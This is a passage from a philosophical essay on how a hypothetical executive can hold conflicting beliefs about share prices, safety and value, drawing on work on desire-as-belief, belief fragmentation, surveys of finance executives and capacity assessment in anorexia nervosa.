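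$$P(\mathring{A})=P(H\mid A)$$

Anyone who satisfies the thesis must therefore treat her credence in Å as conditional on A. She cannot assign credences to A and Å as if they were unrelated propositions, as in the table, so Lewis assumed something his opponents must deny.

Even if Campbell is right about that, the thesis may still fail. Lewis argued in 1976 that there is no general way to find a single proposition whose credence always matches a given conditional credence. If so, no proposition can serve as Å in Campbell's equation. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one he is attacking, and that philosophers still dispute Lewis's 1976 result. An agent who did satisfy the thesis might still have to hold strange opinions. Schwarz's *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief* describes a man called Frederic whose only basic desire is for things to be as they ought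 to be. Frederic's desires can match his beliefs, but he then has to allow for cases in which something both ought to be so and ought not to be so.

Piller was convinced that Lewis's argument had to be flawed because it would prove too much. The executive works out that skipping the overhaul has the highest expected utility, so she believes that skipping it is best in decision theory's sense. If no belief could rationally require a desire, this belief would not require her to want to skip the overhaul, and decision theory could not guide anyone who reflected on it.

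Lewis refuted, at most, the claim that the strength of a desire equals the credence that its object is good. The colleague can call the executive wrong without relying on that claim. He can say that she believes a ten-point rise is ten times as good as it is, and that she desires it accordingly, as she should under Broome's formula.

### What could count as evidence against a value

If the colleague is right, the executive has held a false belief for years while reading every report on the plant. Any of Gregory's four faults would mean that she reasoned badly, but she may have kept the belief without doing so.

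Many philosophers, including Hume, have thought that facts about how things are never entail a conclusion about what is good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, built a model in which the facts don't even make such a conclusion more or less probable. They treat each possible world as a pair made up of a factual state, which might cover all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good or what ought to be. The probability of the pair is the probability of the factual state multiplied by the probability of the evaluative state.

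Suppose the executive is 80 per cent confident that the share price matters most and 20 per cent confident that safety does. She also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of injuries at the plant this year.

| | The price matters most | Safety matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| No injuries | 0.32 | 0.08 |

When she learns that people have been hurt, she rules out the bottom row. Her credence that the price matters most is now 0.48 divided by 0.60, which is 0.8, the same as before. The same would happen with any other fact about the plant. She could be quite wrong about what matters without contradicting anything else she believes.

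These credences are coherent, and she holds them all in a single compartment. She takes full account of the accident report, and it doesn't change her belief about the price, so we don't need to suppose that a separate compartment shields that belief from the report.

Bradley and List use the decathlon to show how the two kinds of fact fit together. The first kind covers an athlete's times and distances, and the second covers how much each event should count towards being a good athlete. Together they determine the athlete's merit, but measuring times more accurately will not help anyone decide how much the 100 metres should count against the high jump.

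Bradley and List accept that values may depend on facts, since two plants that are alike in every other way can hardly differ in how good they are. But a person can be certain of all the facts and still be unsure which evaluative state goes with them, because we don't know which theory of value is correct.

The model shows only that the executive could be isolated in this way, and Bradley and List don't claim that the two kinds of proposition can always be kept apart. The multiplication rule is an assumption about her credences, and it fails if she takes any fact as a sign of what matters. For example, she might think that people who have run both a factory and a trading desk are good judges of what matters. If she then learns that most of them put safety first, that fact about their opinions should make her less confident in her own.

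Realists about value can build on this. They can agree that no measurement refutes an evaluative belief, and say that the evidence comes from elsewhere: from our intuitions about particular cases, from arguments, and from comparing one case with another. Suppose the executive reads a full account of a death at the plant and finds that she cannot regard it as a fair exchange for ten points. She thinks she would have had that reaction with probability 0.9 if safety matters most, and with probability 0.3 if the price does. Her credence that the price matters most should then fall from 0.8 to

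$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.9}\approx 0.57$$

A second reaction of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, would bring it down to about 0.31.

It is hard to say where she gets the 0.9 and the 0.3. If she attributes her reaction to squeamishness, and thinks she would have had it just as readily either way, the two numbers are equal and her credence stays at 0.8. No fact about the plant requires her to think otherwise. A realist can answer that vision has the same problem, since we check what we see mainly by looking again or using other senses. That seems a fair answer to someone who doubts all intuitions, but it doesn't tell the executive which of her intuitions to trust.

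The executive's position is even more awkward on Stampe and Oddie's theory, because her desire for a high price is itself an appearance that a high price is good, and so seems to be evidence that it is. McCormack defends a theory of this type and thinks it can explain why some desires resist correction. He proposes that desires come from an emotional capacity for telling what is valuable, and that the way people exercise this capacity can make certain kinds of desire insensitive to evidence. A high price might then still look good to the executive after she stopped believing it was, much as a stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight.

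Comparing cases relies less on any single reaction. A company can replace every ten of its shares with one new share. Other things being equal, the share price rises tenfold, and every shareholder still owns the same fraction of the firm. An executive who wants a high share price for its own sake ought to be delighted. If she finds the idea silly instead, she has a reason to doubt that the price is what matters. This reason doesn't depend on new information, since she has known about share consolidations for her whole career.

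The comparison works only because the executive has a second opinion about what is worth doing, which is that a consolidation achieves nothing. If she had replied that a bigger number is always better, nobody could have shown that she was contradicting herself. Arguments of this kind might never work against a person with a single value, but the executive has others. She also believes that a death on the factory floor is worse than a bad quarter. That is a belief about what matters, just like her belief that the price matters most, so the gap between facts and values cannot explain how she manages to hold both.

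## How can one mind hold beliefs that conflict?

The executive is not unusual in holding conflicting beliefs. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis reported having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton, where he taught, ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

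Egan describes how Lewis would behave with these beliefs. If you stopped him on Nassau Street and asked which way was north, he would point across the street. On the train, he would point along the track. In either place he would tell you that the street and the railway were parallel, and to get from one to the other he would set off at a right angle.

No single consistent set of beliefs explains all of this. If he thinks that the street and the railway both run east–west, that explains what he does on the street but not what he does on the train. If he thinks that both run north–south, that explains only what he does on the train. Giving him a credence of 0.5 in each doesn't help, because he would hesitate in both places, and he doesn't in either.

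We could drop the requirement of consistency and put all three beliefs into one set. Egan thinks this is no better, because it is hard to say how someone would act if he believed that Princeton had an impossible layout. Perhaps he would choose his turns at random, or read up on exotic geometry. Lewis instead acts as if he had an ordinary picture of the town, but a different one on the street than on the train.

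Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, and that the whole collection appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. Egan prefers the philosopher Seth Yalcin's version, in which we have an atlas and choose a map from it. Both of Lewis's maps show the street and the railway as parallel, so the belief that they are parallel guides him whichever map he uses. The maps differ over which direction the street and railway run.

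People can also fail to use a belief that nothing else in their minds contradicts. In Egan's example, Lucille can't answer when someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". She needed the same information for both questions and had it all along. In another of his cases, which a friend told him as a true story, a storm cuts off the power during a film, so the friend goes upstairs to check email instead, on a computer that runs on the same electricity. When the computer doesn't start, the natural reaction is to slap one's forehead, which is not how people react to learning something new.

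### What is available for which purpose

An atlas doesn't show when its owner uses each map. Someone who used Lewis's two maps the other way round would have the same atlas but point in different directions. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) propose a model that also covers when information is used. They compare an ordinary phone book with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed the same entries in order of number. A hacker who had a number and needed a name could find it at once in the reverse book, but would have had to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one.

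Human memory has the same limitation. Elga and Rayo imagine a man, Jack, who can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but can't produce her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. They represent him with an access table, which lists situations that call for a choice and the information he can immediately use in each. The row for "given a name, asked for the apartment" contains the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, while the row for "given the apartment, asked for a name" contains nothing useful.

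An access table for the executive might look like this.

| Situation | What she can use |
|---|---|
| Forecasting her firm's share price for Friday | A false rumour raised the price, and the firm's worth did not change |
| Valuing a rival she might buy | A share price can be far from what a firm is worth |
| Deciding whether to repair the plant | The share price measures what the firm is worth, and it matters most |
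| Visiting an injured worker | A death is worse than a bad quarter |

Each row is consistent, and under the model she will do whatever makes sense given her desires and the row she is in. In the version with credences, she maximises expected utility using the credences in that row. So she can calculate as carefully about the repairs as about Friday's price. Psychiatrists have described something similar in people with delusions and call it double bookkeeping.

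Describing her as simply confused about share prices would be less informative. Elga and Rayo show why with the example of two witnesses. One picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard, and the other does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, and both could be said to believe that the man had one and that he didn't, but a detective would need to know which witness was which. Similarly, an executive who trusted the price when forecasting and distrusted it when deciding about repairs would have the same conflicting beliefs as ours, but she would forecast poorly and keep her plant safe.

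More than one row can apply at the same time. Egan describes a chess player who plays shrewdly while giving his friends terrible advice about their own games. In a single meeting, the executive could say that Tuesday's rise will be gone by Friday and also defend the delayed repairs by pointing to how well the shares are doing.

On this model, the executive can also correct herself without learning a new fact. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have to think about it, though they have known how to spell "dreamt" since childhood. Elga and Rayo suggest that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. The same kind of change would occur in the executive if she noticed that what she knows about rumours bears on the repairs. This change would not help her if her problem were only a desire, because an access table lists only information.

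### One web or many fragments

Elga and Rayo take no position on what in the brain makes information available in one situation and not in another. Bendaña and Mandelbaum do take one in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021). They contrast a theory of how the mind stores beliefs with an older view, usually associated with Quine, in which all of a person's beliefs form a single web, and they define each view by five theses.

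| The web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| Unity: all beliefs are in one store | Isolation: beliefs are in separate stores, and the mind can open one without the others |
| Quineanism: revising a belief takes the whole set of beliefs into account | Locality: revision normally happens inside one fragment at a time |
| Consistency: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to fit it | Inconsistency: a contradiction inside a fragment sets off a revision, but a contradiction between two fragments need not |
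| Uniqueness: there is only one copy of each belief | Redundancy: several fragments may contain copies of the same belief |
| Conservatism: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is | Multiple resistance: the beliefs hardest to change are those with the most copies |

The web and fragment views make different predictions. If beliefs form a web, people should drop any belief that new information contradicts, and moving them to another room should not affect what they remember or conclude unless the room matters to the task. If beliefs are stored in fragments, people should hold many contradictions, and a change of surroundings should often change their answers. The web view also predicts that the truths of logic and arithmetic are the hardest beliefs to give up, since giving one up would mean revising endlessly many others. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead expect the hardest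 to be beliefs about oneself, such as that one is a good or clever person.

Some of the evidence for the fragmentation view comes from conditioning. An experimenter rings a bell before feeding a dog until the dog salivates at the sound. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving any food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes the dog salivate again, although it has had no further training. The same happens with people, and in one study the old association came back after as many as 160 trials in the second room. It can also return in the same room if enough time passes. On the fragmentation view, training in the second room changed only the copy of the association that the dog uses there.

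I don't find this the most persuasive part of their case. A defender of the web can reply that the dog has learned one consistent thing, which is true in its case: the bell means food in the first room but not in the second.

In an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and for some participants the next message withdrew this. After ten minutes on another task, they answered questions about the fire. Ninety per cent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas. One explained the toxic fumes as "burning paint", and another explained the intensity of the fire by "the pressurized cylinders". Yet over 90 per cent of the same group recalled the correction when asked. Bendaña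 and Mandelbaum conclude that these participants believed both messages, and used the first to answer questions about causes and the second to answer questions about corrections.

Participants who were just unsure which message to trust would probably have hedged more. But nobody had given them another cause for the fire, so some may have offered the only explanation available without quite believing it.

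An experiment by Anderson and Kellam is closer to the executive's case. They asked people to think about how a taste for risk might be connected with being a good firefighter, and the participants came to believe in a connection. The participants then saw graphs that contradicted this belief. They understood and accepted the graphs, and used them to answer general questions, but returned to their original belief for questions about particular cases. Someone who had learned about share prices in this way could lecture soundly on how badly they measure worth, and then decide about a particular plant by looking at the share price.

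People also hold contradictory beliefs about things they know. Fazio and colleagues found that reading the sentence "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made participants more inclined to think it true later, even if they could correctly name the skirt when asked. After one repetition, participants who had to choose between true and false accepted about half of the statements they knew to be false. If their beliefs formed a single web with one entry for kilts, knowing the right answer should have protected them.

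Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, and waiting three weeks increased the benefit. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this to mean that the two guesses drew on different fragments. The same result could occur if each person made two random guesses from one vague opinion, since averaging would cancel some of the randomness. The longer wait would help by letting people forget their first guess.

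Together, these experiments are strong evidence against a strict web, in which the mind revises all its other beliefs to fit any new one, but weaker evidence that the mind has separate stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are cautious about this and suspect that the truth lies somewhere between the two views.

### Physicians who reject evolution and use it

A well-known example of fragmentation is how some doctors think about evolution. For *Muslims and evolution* (2013), Everhart and Hameed interviewed 23 physicians of Pakistani origin at a convention in the United States in July 2010. Fourteen accepted the theory of evolution, three rejected it, and six gave other answers, such as that they were impressed with the idea but not entirely convinced. Twenty of the 23 thought evolution was relevant to medicine, including two of the three who rejected it. One man who rejected evolution thought humans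 shared genes with apes and bacteria, but said his religious beliefs prevented him from accepting that humans had evolved from earlier species.

These answers are less contradictory than they first appear. Two of the three who rejected evolution still thought it possible in microbes, which is enough for a doctor to find the theory useful when bacteria become resistant to a drug. Everhart and Hameed thought that "evolution" had several meanings for these doctors, depending on whether the conversation was about religion, medicine or science, and did not conclude that anyone held contradictory beliefs. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, recommends looking for this kind of explanation first. If a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, you would wonder what he means by "vegetarian" before deciding that his mind is fragmented.

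The law professor Dan Kahan made the doctors famous by combining them into one man, an oncologist who disbelieves in evolution at home and believes in it at work. In the 2013 study, the doctors answered questions about religion and medicine in the same short interview, and nobody observed them at home. Kahan also drew on a later paper of Hameed's. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2014), he interprets the oncologist as not contradicting himself, and concludes that compartments are the wrong explanation. Kahan suggests that what someone believes depends partly on what the belief is for. On this view, the oncologist accepts evolution to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer and to belong to a profession he admires, and rejects it to belong to a religious community. Kahan thinks this is why the oncologist insists that the evolution he accepts and the evolution he rejects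 are "entirely different things". In *The making of a Pakistani Veterinarian in Kentucky*, Kahan adds that each belief is part of a cluster of mental states that lets a person act in a certain role, and that one can't identify the belief apart from its cluster.

This may be a good account of what the oncologist feels, but as a general test for contradiction it seems too easy to pass, because anyone who benefited from two conflicting beliefs in different ways would pass it. Lewis would pass, since he used his beliefs differently in town and on the train, but at least one of his maps was wrong, and a visitor who followed it would have got lost.

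The test doesn't help the executive either. Her belief that prices follow rumours makes her a good forecaster, and her belief that the price measures worth lets her feel that she is running the firm well. Kahan says the oncologist he describes is lucky, because belonging to his community doesn't get in the way of treating cancer. The executive doesn't have this luck, because she consults the same price that she expects to fall by Friday when she decides about the repairs. If she is wrong about what it measures, people may be hurt, whatever she gains from the belief.

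In *What's to explain?*, Kahan reports that a correspondent asked why anyone expects people to be consistent. Whether they should be is a separate question. Bendana (2024) points out in *Fragmentation and Some Applications* that if no rule of rationality applies across fragments, it can't be irrational for them to conflict.

### Do fragments explain anything?

We can say the executive ignores what she knows about rumours when she decides about the repairs because the fragment containing this knowledge is inactive. But our only evidence that the fragment is inactive is that she ignores the knowledge.

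Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the theory is circular. It seems to offer a law that if you believe something, and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to act as if it is true. But a fragment's being active just means that its beliefs guide what you do. The law therefore amounts only to the claim that you are disposed to act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true.

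A more modest law would be that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true in some circumstances. Norby objects that you also do this with things you don't believe. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, though you know the tooth isn't gold. Philosophers call this accepting something without believing it. You act as if the tooth is gold in this situation, so you fit the modest law just as someone who believes it would.

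Norby accepts that people fail to use what they know, but he thinks research on memory already explains why. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you the letters "Sal", and a picture of an octopus may remind you of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders. Each memory has its own cues, which partly overlap with the cues for others. Norby argues that once psychologists have identified these cues, appealing to fragments explains nothing more.

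The best reply is that fragments would explain why certain beliefs come to mind together. If every belief had its own cues, recalling one should help you recall others on related subjects. If the mind groups beliefs by where it acquired them, recalling one should also help you recall unrelated beliefs acquired in the same place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the mind does group beliefs this way, at least at first. In their example, you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. A mention of the café should then help you remember that cowards are pusillanimous.

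They cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues as support. Participants memorised twenty everyday objects from a blue basket, and on a later day learned a second set laid out on a table. Before the second set, the experimenters took one group back to the original room and reminded them of the first session. The others learned the second set in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded group later tried to recall the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first set when recalling the second. The other group mixed up far fewer objects, and did so equally in both directions. If the reminder had opened the fragment for the first set, the new objects would have been stored there, which would explain why the reminded group's mistakes ran only one way.

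Norby could answer that memory researchers explain this result by the updating of a reactivated memory, without mentioning fragments. Remembering a basket of household objects is also very different from holding an opinion about share prices. But the hypothesis is not trivial, because it predicts which cues should matter.

Elga and Rayo can't give this reply, because they make no claim about how the mind stores information. They admit that an access table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would only list what a person does. They therefore ask for the fewest rows that still account for most of the person's rational behaviour. The executive's table has four rows. If we had drawn it up from her past decisions, and it then correctly predicted how she would respond to a faulty product that the firm might have to recall, it would do more than list those decisions. *Belief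 Fragments and Mental Files* warns that fragments may turn out to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Elga and Rayo's account is more at risk of explaining too little, while Bendaña and Mandelbaum's is more at risk of being refuted by the evidence.

The problem about acceptance has a partial answer. Elga and Rayo count someone as believing something only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief, so a single row isn't enough. If your friend stopped talking about his hat and offered you a bet that the tooth was gold, you would refuse it. Lewis, on the train, would have bet on the railway running north. The executive might be in either position. If she tells the board that the price shows how healthy the firm is, but would never bet her own savings on it, she is only accepting it for the meeting. This makes the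 difference between believing and accepting a matter of degree, which Norby would probably dislike. He prefers the older view that people act on their beliefs in a wide range of situations, which separates the two more sharply, but he concedes that it doesn't explain the Nassau Street case.

A related objection is that a belief should guide us whenever it is relevant, so one that we ignore when it is relevant is not really a belief. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, replies that this confuses relevance to a topic with relevance to a task. An astronomer who worships the sun has two sets of ideas about it but needs only one of them at the telescope. On this account, the executive can really believe what she knows about rumours even if she doesn't use it in every decision about the firm. Ignoring it can still do harm, because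 a false rumour can make the firm look healthier than it is, and that matters as much for deciding about the repairs as for forecasting.

### Passive and motivated compartments

The executive may not be keeping her beliefs apart on purpose, even if the connection between them seems obvious. Kaj Sotala warns in *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon* that a connection is often obvious only to people who know the subject well. He describes an informal survey in which two students phoned thirty people and asked what would happen to a pen dropped on the moon. Forty-seven per cent correctly answered that it would fall. The students then asked those who got it wrong why the Apollo astronauts hadn't floated away. About a fifth changed their answer, and about half replied that the astronauts were wearing heavy boots.

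People have no motive for being wrong about whether a pen would fall on the Moon. Sotala nearly answered that it would hover, until he remembered that astronauts had walked there. He concludes that most compartments are missing connections between beliefs. Like Salamon, he thinks people have too many beliefs to compare them all, and he adds that they often don't know which lessons from one subject apply to another. He suspects that people deliberately keep beliefs apart in a minority of cases. A telephone survey of thirty people can't establish how small that minority is, but it does show that people can ignore a contradiction without having a motive to.

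Some arithmetic supports him. Lewis could have compared his beliefs two at a time for ever without finding a problem, since every pair was consistent. The same is true of the executive's three beliefs about the share price, Tuesday's rumour and the firm's worth. To find such conflicts one has to check beliefs in threes, and a person with only a thousand beliefs has

$$\binom{1000}{3}=\frac{1000\times 999\times 998}{6}=166{,}167{,}000$$

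sets of three. Checking one set per second, without sleeping, would take more than five years. Other conflicts need four beliefs or forty. A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out that checking a whole set of beliefs at once is a version of a famous problem in computer science, for which nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. Trying every combination of true and false for a hundred statements would mean going through about 10<sup>30</sup> of them.

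Some failures to see what follows from one's beliefs may not involve compartments. Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who knows the rules and can see the whole board. The rules and the position determine which of two moves is better, and he chooses the worse one. He is using all of his information but can't work out what follows from it.

The executive's case is much easier than chess. She already uses two of the three beliefs together whenever she forecasts the price, so she would only have to ask whether the third fits with them, but she might never have asked. If the mind follows what Bendaña and Mandelbaum call the "let sleeping dogs lie" principle, it stops searching once it finds the fragment it needs. She forecasts with her finance staff and decides about repairs with her plant managers, and neither group has a reason to bring up the other's subject.

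In a motivated compartment, something must separate beliefs that would otherwise come together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that when two contradictory fragments are active at once, the person feels uncomfortable and the mind tries to combine them into one consistent fragment. It may delete the weaker belief, or move it to another fragment and cut its connections to the rest, so that it is less likely to come up again. People can postpone this by thinking about something else or getting drunk, but the discomfort will return as long as the contradiction remains.

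Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that when beliefs conflict, the ones people hold about themselves usually prevail. In one experiment, people who had to endure stronger electric shocks to join a group liked the group more. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this as an unconscious argument that the group must be good, because only an idiot would suffer so much for a bad one. The executive's version of the argument would run as follows.

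1. I have given twenty years to the share price.
2. Only a fool would do that if the price were a poor measure of the firm.
3. I am not a fool.
4. So the price must be a good measure of the firm.

She might reach this conclusion without feeling that she was avoiding anything. There is some evidence that people do reason this way. People with low self-esteem, who are less sure of the third premise, don't come to value things more after suffering for them. If the explanation is right, the executives with the highest opinion of their own judgement should be the hardest to correct.

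It is harder to tell which kind of compartment a particular person has. One might expect a passive compartment to disappear as soon as somebody points out the contradiction, but the people who talked about heavy boots had just heard about the astronauts. (Another of Sotala's readers suggested that they were defending an answer they had already given. If so, a passive compartment can become a motivated one within a minute.)

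The way the executive thinks about other firms is a better test. When a banker suggests that she buy a rival, she immediately asks whether its price reflects its orders and machines or only last month's rumours. She has never asked this about her own firm, though she has the skill and the facts to do so. She may not be avoiding the question, because people usually ask what a firm is worth when they are thinking of buying it, and nobody has ever offered to sell her the firm she runs.

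Someone could therefore ask her to value her firm as a potential outside buyer would, and to compare the result with her decision about the repairs. If her compartment is passive, she should react like the person in front of the dead computer. If it is motivated, she may produce an excellent valuation and then explain why it has no bearing on the repairs. As the heavy boots example suggests, one bad explanation would prove little. It would be stronger evidence if she replaced each failed explanation with a new one, and if she would have laughed at all of them if the rival's owner had offered them.

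She might also agree that the price is a poor measure of the firm and still delay the repairs, because she wants a high price for its own sake. Connecting her beliefs would then have corrected a factual mistake without changing her choice.

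## What do people ruled by one value understand about it?

The executive is invented, but many real executives say they would cut maintenance for much the same reason. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed senior financial executives at 401 firms and interviewed 20 more. Only about one in ten of the people approached answered, and 78 per cent of those who did said they would give up some of the firm's long-term value to keep its reported earnings smooth. More than 80 per cent thought a firm could maintain or raise its share price by meeting its earnings targets, and this was largely why they cared about earnings.

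*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), a later report on the same survey, describes what the executives would do if their firm looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter. Eighty per cent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the firm's value. They were much less willing to adjust the accounts, even legally. One finance chief pointed out that auditors can question a firm's accounting policies but can't easily challenge its ordinary business decisions.

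The executives also considered an imaginary project that would return 16 per cent to a firm whose capital cost it 12 per cent. If the project lasted one year, turning it down would cost shareholders about $3.57 in present value for every $100 the firm did not invest:

$$\frac{116}{1.12}-100\approx 3.57$$

The executives put the chance of accepting the project at 80 per cent when the firm could accept it and still report exactly the earnings that analysts expected. The chance fell to 59 per cent when accepting meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share, and to about 52 per cent when the firm would miss by at least fifty cents whatever it did. The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected such a firm to accept the project because it would miss the forecast anyway.

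The executives had a detailed theory of why small misses matter. They said investors assume that any well-run firm can find an extra cent or two of earnings when it needs to, and so conclude that a firm that misses by a cent has probably used up its reserves and may be hiding other problems. One compared it to seeing a single cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs, who said the best earnings are repeatable, backed by real cash and free of one-off items. Someone who believes this should be able to see that skipping maintenance to reach a target makes the reported figure a worse guide to the firm.

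The economist Michael Jensen thought that some managers knew even more than this. His *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) describes what happens when a share price rises far above what a firm is worth. By definition, the firm can't earn enough to justify the price except by luck. Jensen compares the experience to heroin. At first the managers enjoy it, because the press and investors admire them and their share options gain value. Later they realise that they can't deliver what the market expects, so they buy other companies or spend heavily on poor projects to look as if they are still growing, and some commit fraud. Jensen guessed that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion of real value by trying to defend the excess $40 billion.

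Jensen argues that managers who falsify accounts to support a share price must know the price is too high, or they would not risk prison. He also describes Toby Lenk, the head of the online toy shop eToys, whose stake was worth $850 million after the firm's first day of trading in 1999. Lenk told his finance chief that day, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." The firm then built the capacity for $500 million of sales, sold at most $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after its shares began trading. The argument about fraud is less convincing than the story about Lenk, since a manager might falsify one quarter's accounts to hide what he believes is a temporary setback. Jensen accepts that optimism can mislead managers early on, but he thinks they are mostly afraid by the end.

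These managers may not have overvalued the share price at all, because they may have been acting out of fear for their jobs. More than three quarters of the executives surveyed agreed that concern for their reputation and job prospects helped explain why they wanted to meet targets. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Bonuses seemed to matter much less. In *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, an announcement from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Rajgopal says that finance chiefs dislike the system but have to go along with it to keep their jobs. Most of them thought they were choosing the lesser evil. A manager in that position values a high share price as a means to keeping her job, and she may be quite right about what will happen to her if it falls.

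An executive who wanted a high price for its own sake would go on cutting maintenance even if her job were safe, but nobody asked the executives whether they would. Private firms, which have no listed share price to protect, put more emphasis on cash flow than public firms did, which fits the explanation that executives were responding to pressure. But someone who did love a high price might still prefer to blame the market, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may repeat explanations they learned at business school. The survey is fairly good evidence that people can knowingly damage a firm to protect its share price, but it provides little evidence about whether they have a distorted value.

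### Thinness and the capacity to decide

People with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder, restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight, sometimes until they die. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed patients about accepting or refusing treatment. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Doll and colleagues, 2008) recounts their finding that patients' values could shift and that patients could come to see the illness as part of who they were. Summarising this research, *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* (2017), a paper on the ethics of an experimental treatment, reports that some patients may come to think that being thin is more important than life itself, while others wish to recover but can't make the choice, or make it and can't act on it.

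A patient who ranks thinness above life seems similar to the executive, but she may still want thinness as a means to something else. Van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, suggest that the illness can be a way of coping with painful emotions, including the distress of not knowing what will happen. If thinness only helped a patient cope in this way, she would value it as a means, much as the finance chiefs seem to value a high share price.

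Doctors have a practical reason to learn what these patients understand, because an adult who has the mental capacity to decide may generally refuse treatment, however unwise the refusal. Researchers usually measure this capacity with an interview called the MacCAT-T. The interviewer describes the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, with the risks and benefits of each. The interviewer then asks questions that test four abilities and rates the answers as adequate, partial or inadequate.

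| Ability | What the patient has to do | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the information about the illness and the treatments | 6 |
| Appreciation | Recognise that the information applies to her | 4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and what would follow from them | 8 |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | 2 |

The manual sets no pass mark, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health* (2024), so somebody still has to judge whether a patient's scores are good enough.

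Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022) argue in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* that some patients with long-standing anorexia have the capacity to refuse treatment, even when they know they will die without it. Isis Elzakkers and colleagues studied 70 women at a national specialist centre and compared those with full mental capacity to those with diminished capacity. The women had been ill for almost nine years on average.

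Van Elburg, Elzakkers and colleagues report that the main weakness among the women with diminished capacity was appreciation. A patient with this difficulty may know what the illness does to people but not feel that "this risk applies to me". *First, do no harm* (2022), a reply to doctors who had proposed a definition of terminal anorexia, describes the same pattern, in which patients are often good at listing the risks and benefits of treatment but do not see how these apply to them. Such a patient is wrong about a fact, apart from anything unusual about her values. The executive would be like her if she could explain what happens to badly maintained plants but expected nothing to happen at her own.

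The trouble may also extend beyond thinness. Elzakkers and colleagues gave the women a gambling game that tests whether players learn to pass up quick gains for better long-term results. Women with diminished capacity made poorer decisions, and still did two years later, even after the researchers allowed for depression. Their appreciation also remained poorer, although their physical condition had improved. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa* (2020) reports that this group was still moderately ill at follow-up, while the women who began with full capacity were mildly ill. Only 50 of the 70 women took part in the two-year assessment, so these differences are uncertain.

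A good score is harder to interpret. Suppose a patient says she knows her illness could kill her but being thin matters more. She has understood the risk, applied it to herself, reasoned from it and stated a choice, so she could get full marks. The executive could too, since she knows skipping the overhaul will probably injure people at her own plant. The interview tests how someone reaches a decision, and none of the four abilities includes giving things the importance they deserve.

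Van Elburg and colleagues use "appreciation" more broadly, to include the value a patient places on her illness or treatment. An interviewer who did the same could give this patient a low score, but that score could mean either that she underestimates the danger or that she estimates it correctly and accepts it. Giving her more evidence about the danger might help only if she underestimates it.

Tan and colleagues described Mandy, a fictional patient with anorexia, to 686 senior psychiatrists in the United Kingdom. Seventy-two per cent agreed that her illness almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse treatment, although she could understand the risks intellectually. Eighty-seven per cent thought that people with severe anorexia have difficulties apart from reasoning that make treatment decisions hard, and the same percentage denied that these patients can generally reason properly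 about treatment. Most of the psychiatrists therefore did not think that these patients reason well from a strange value.

Courts in England and Wales have faced the same question. Under their law, a person has capacity only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, and communicate a decision. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* (2016) discusses three cases in which judges found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity. One of the women could understand and repeat what a doctor told her. In another case, the judge said the compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others", so the woman could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating.

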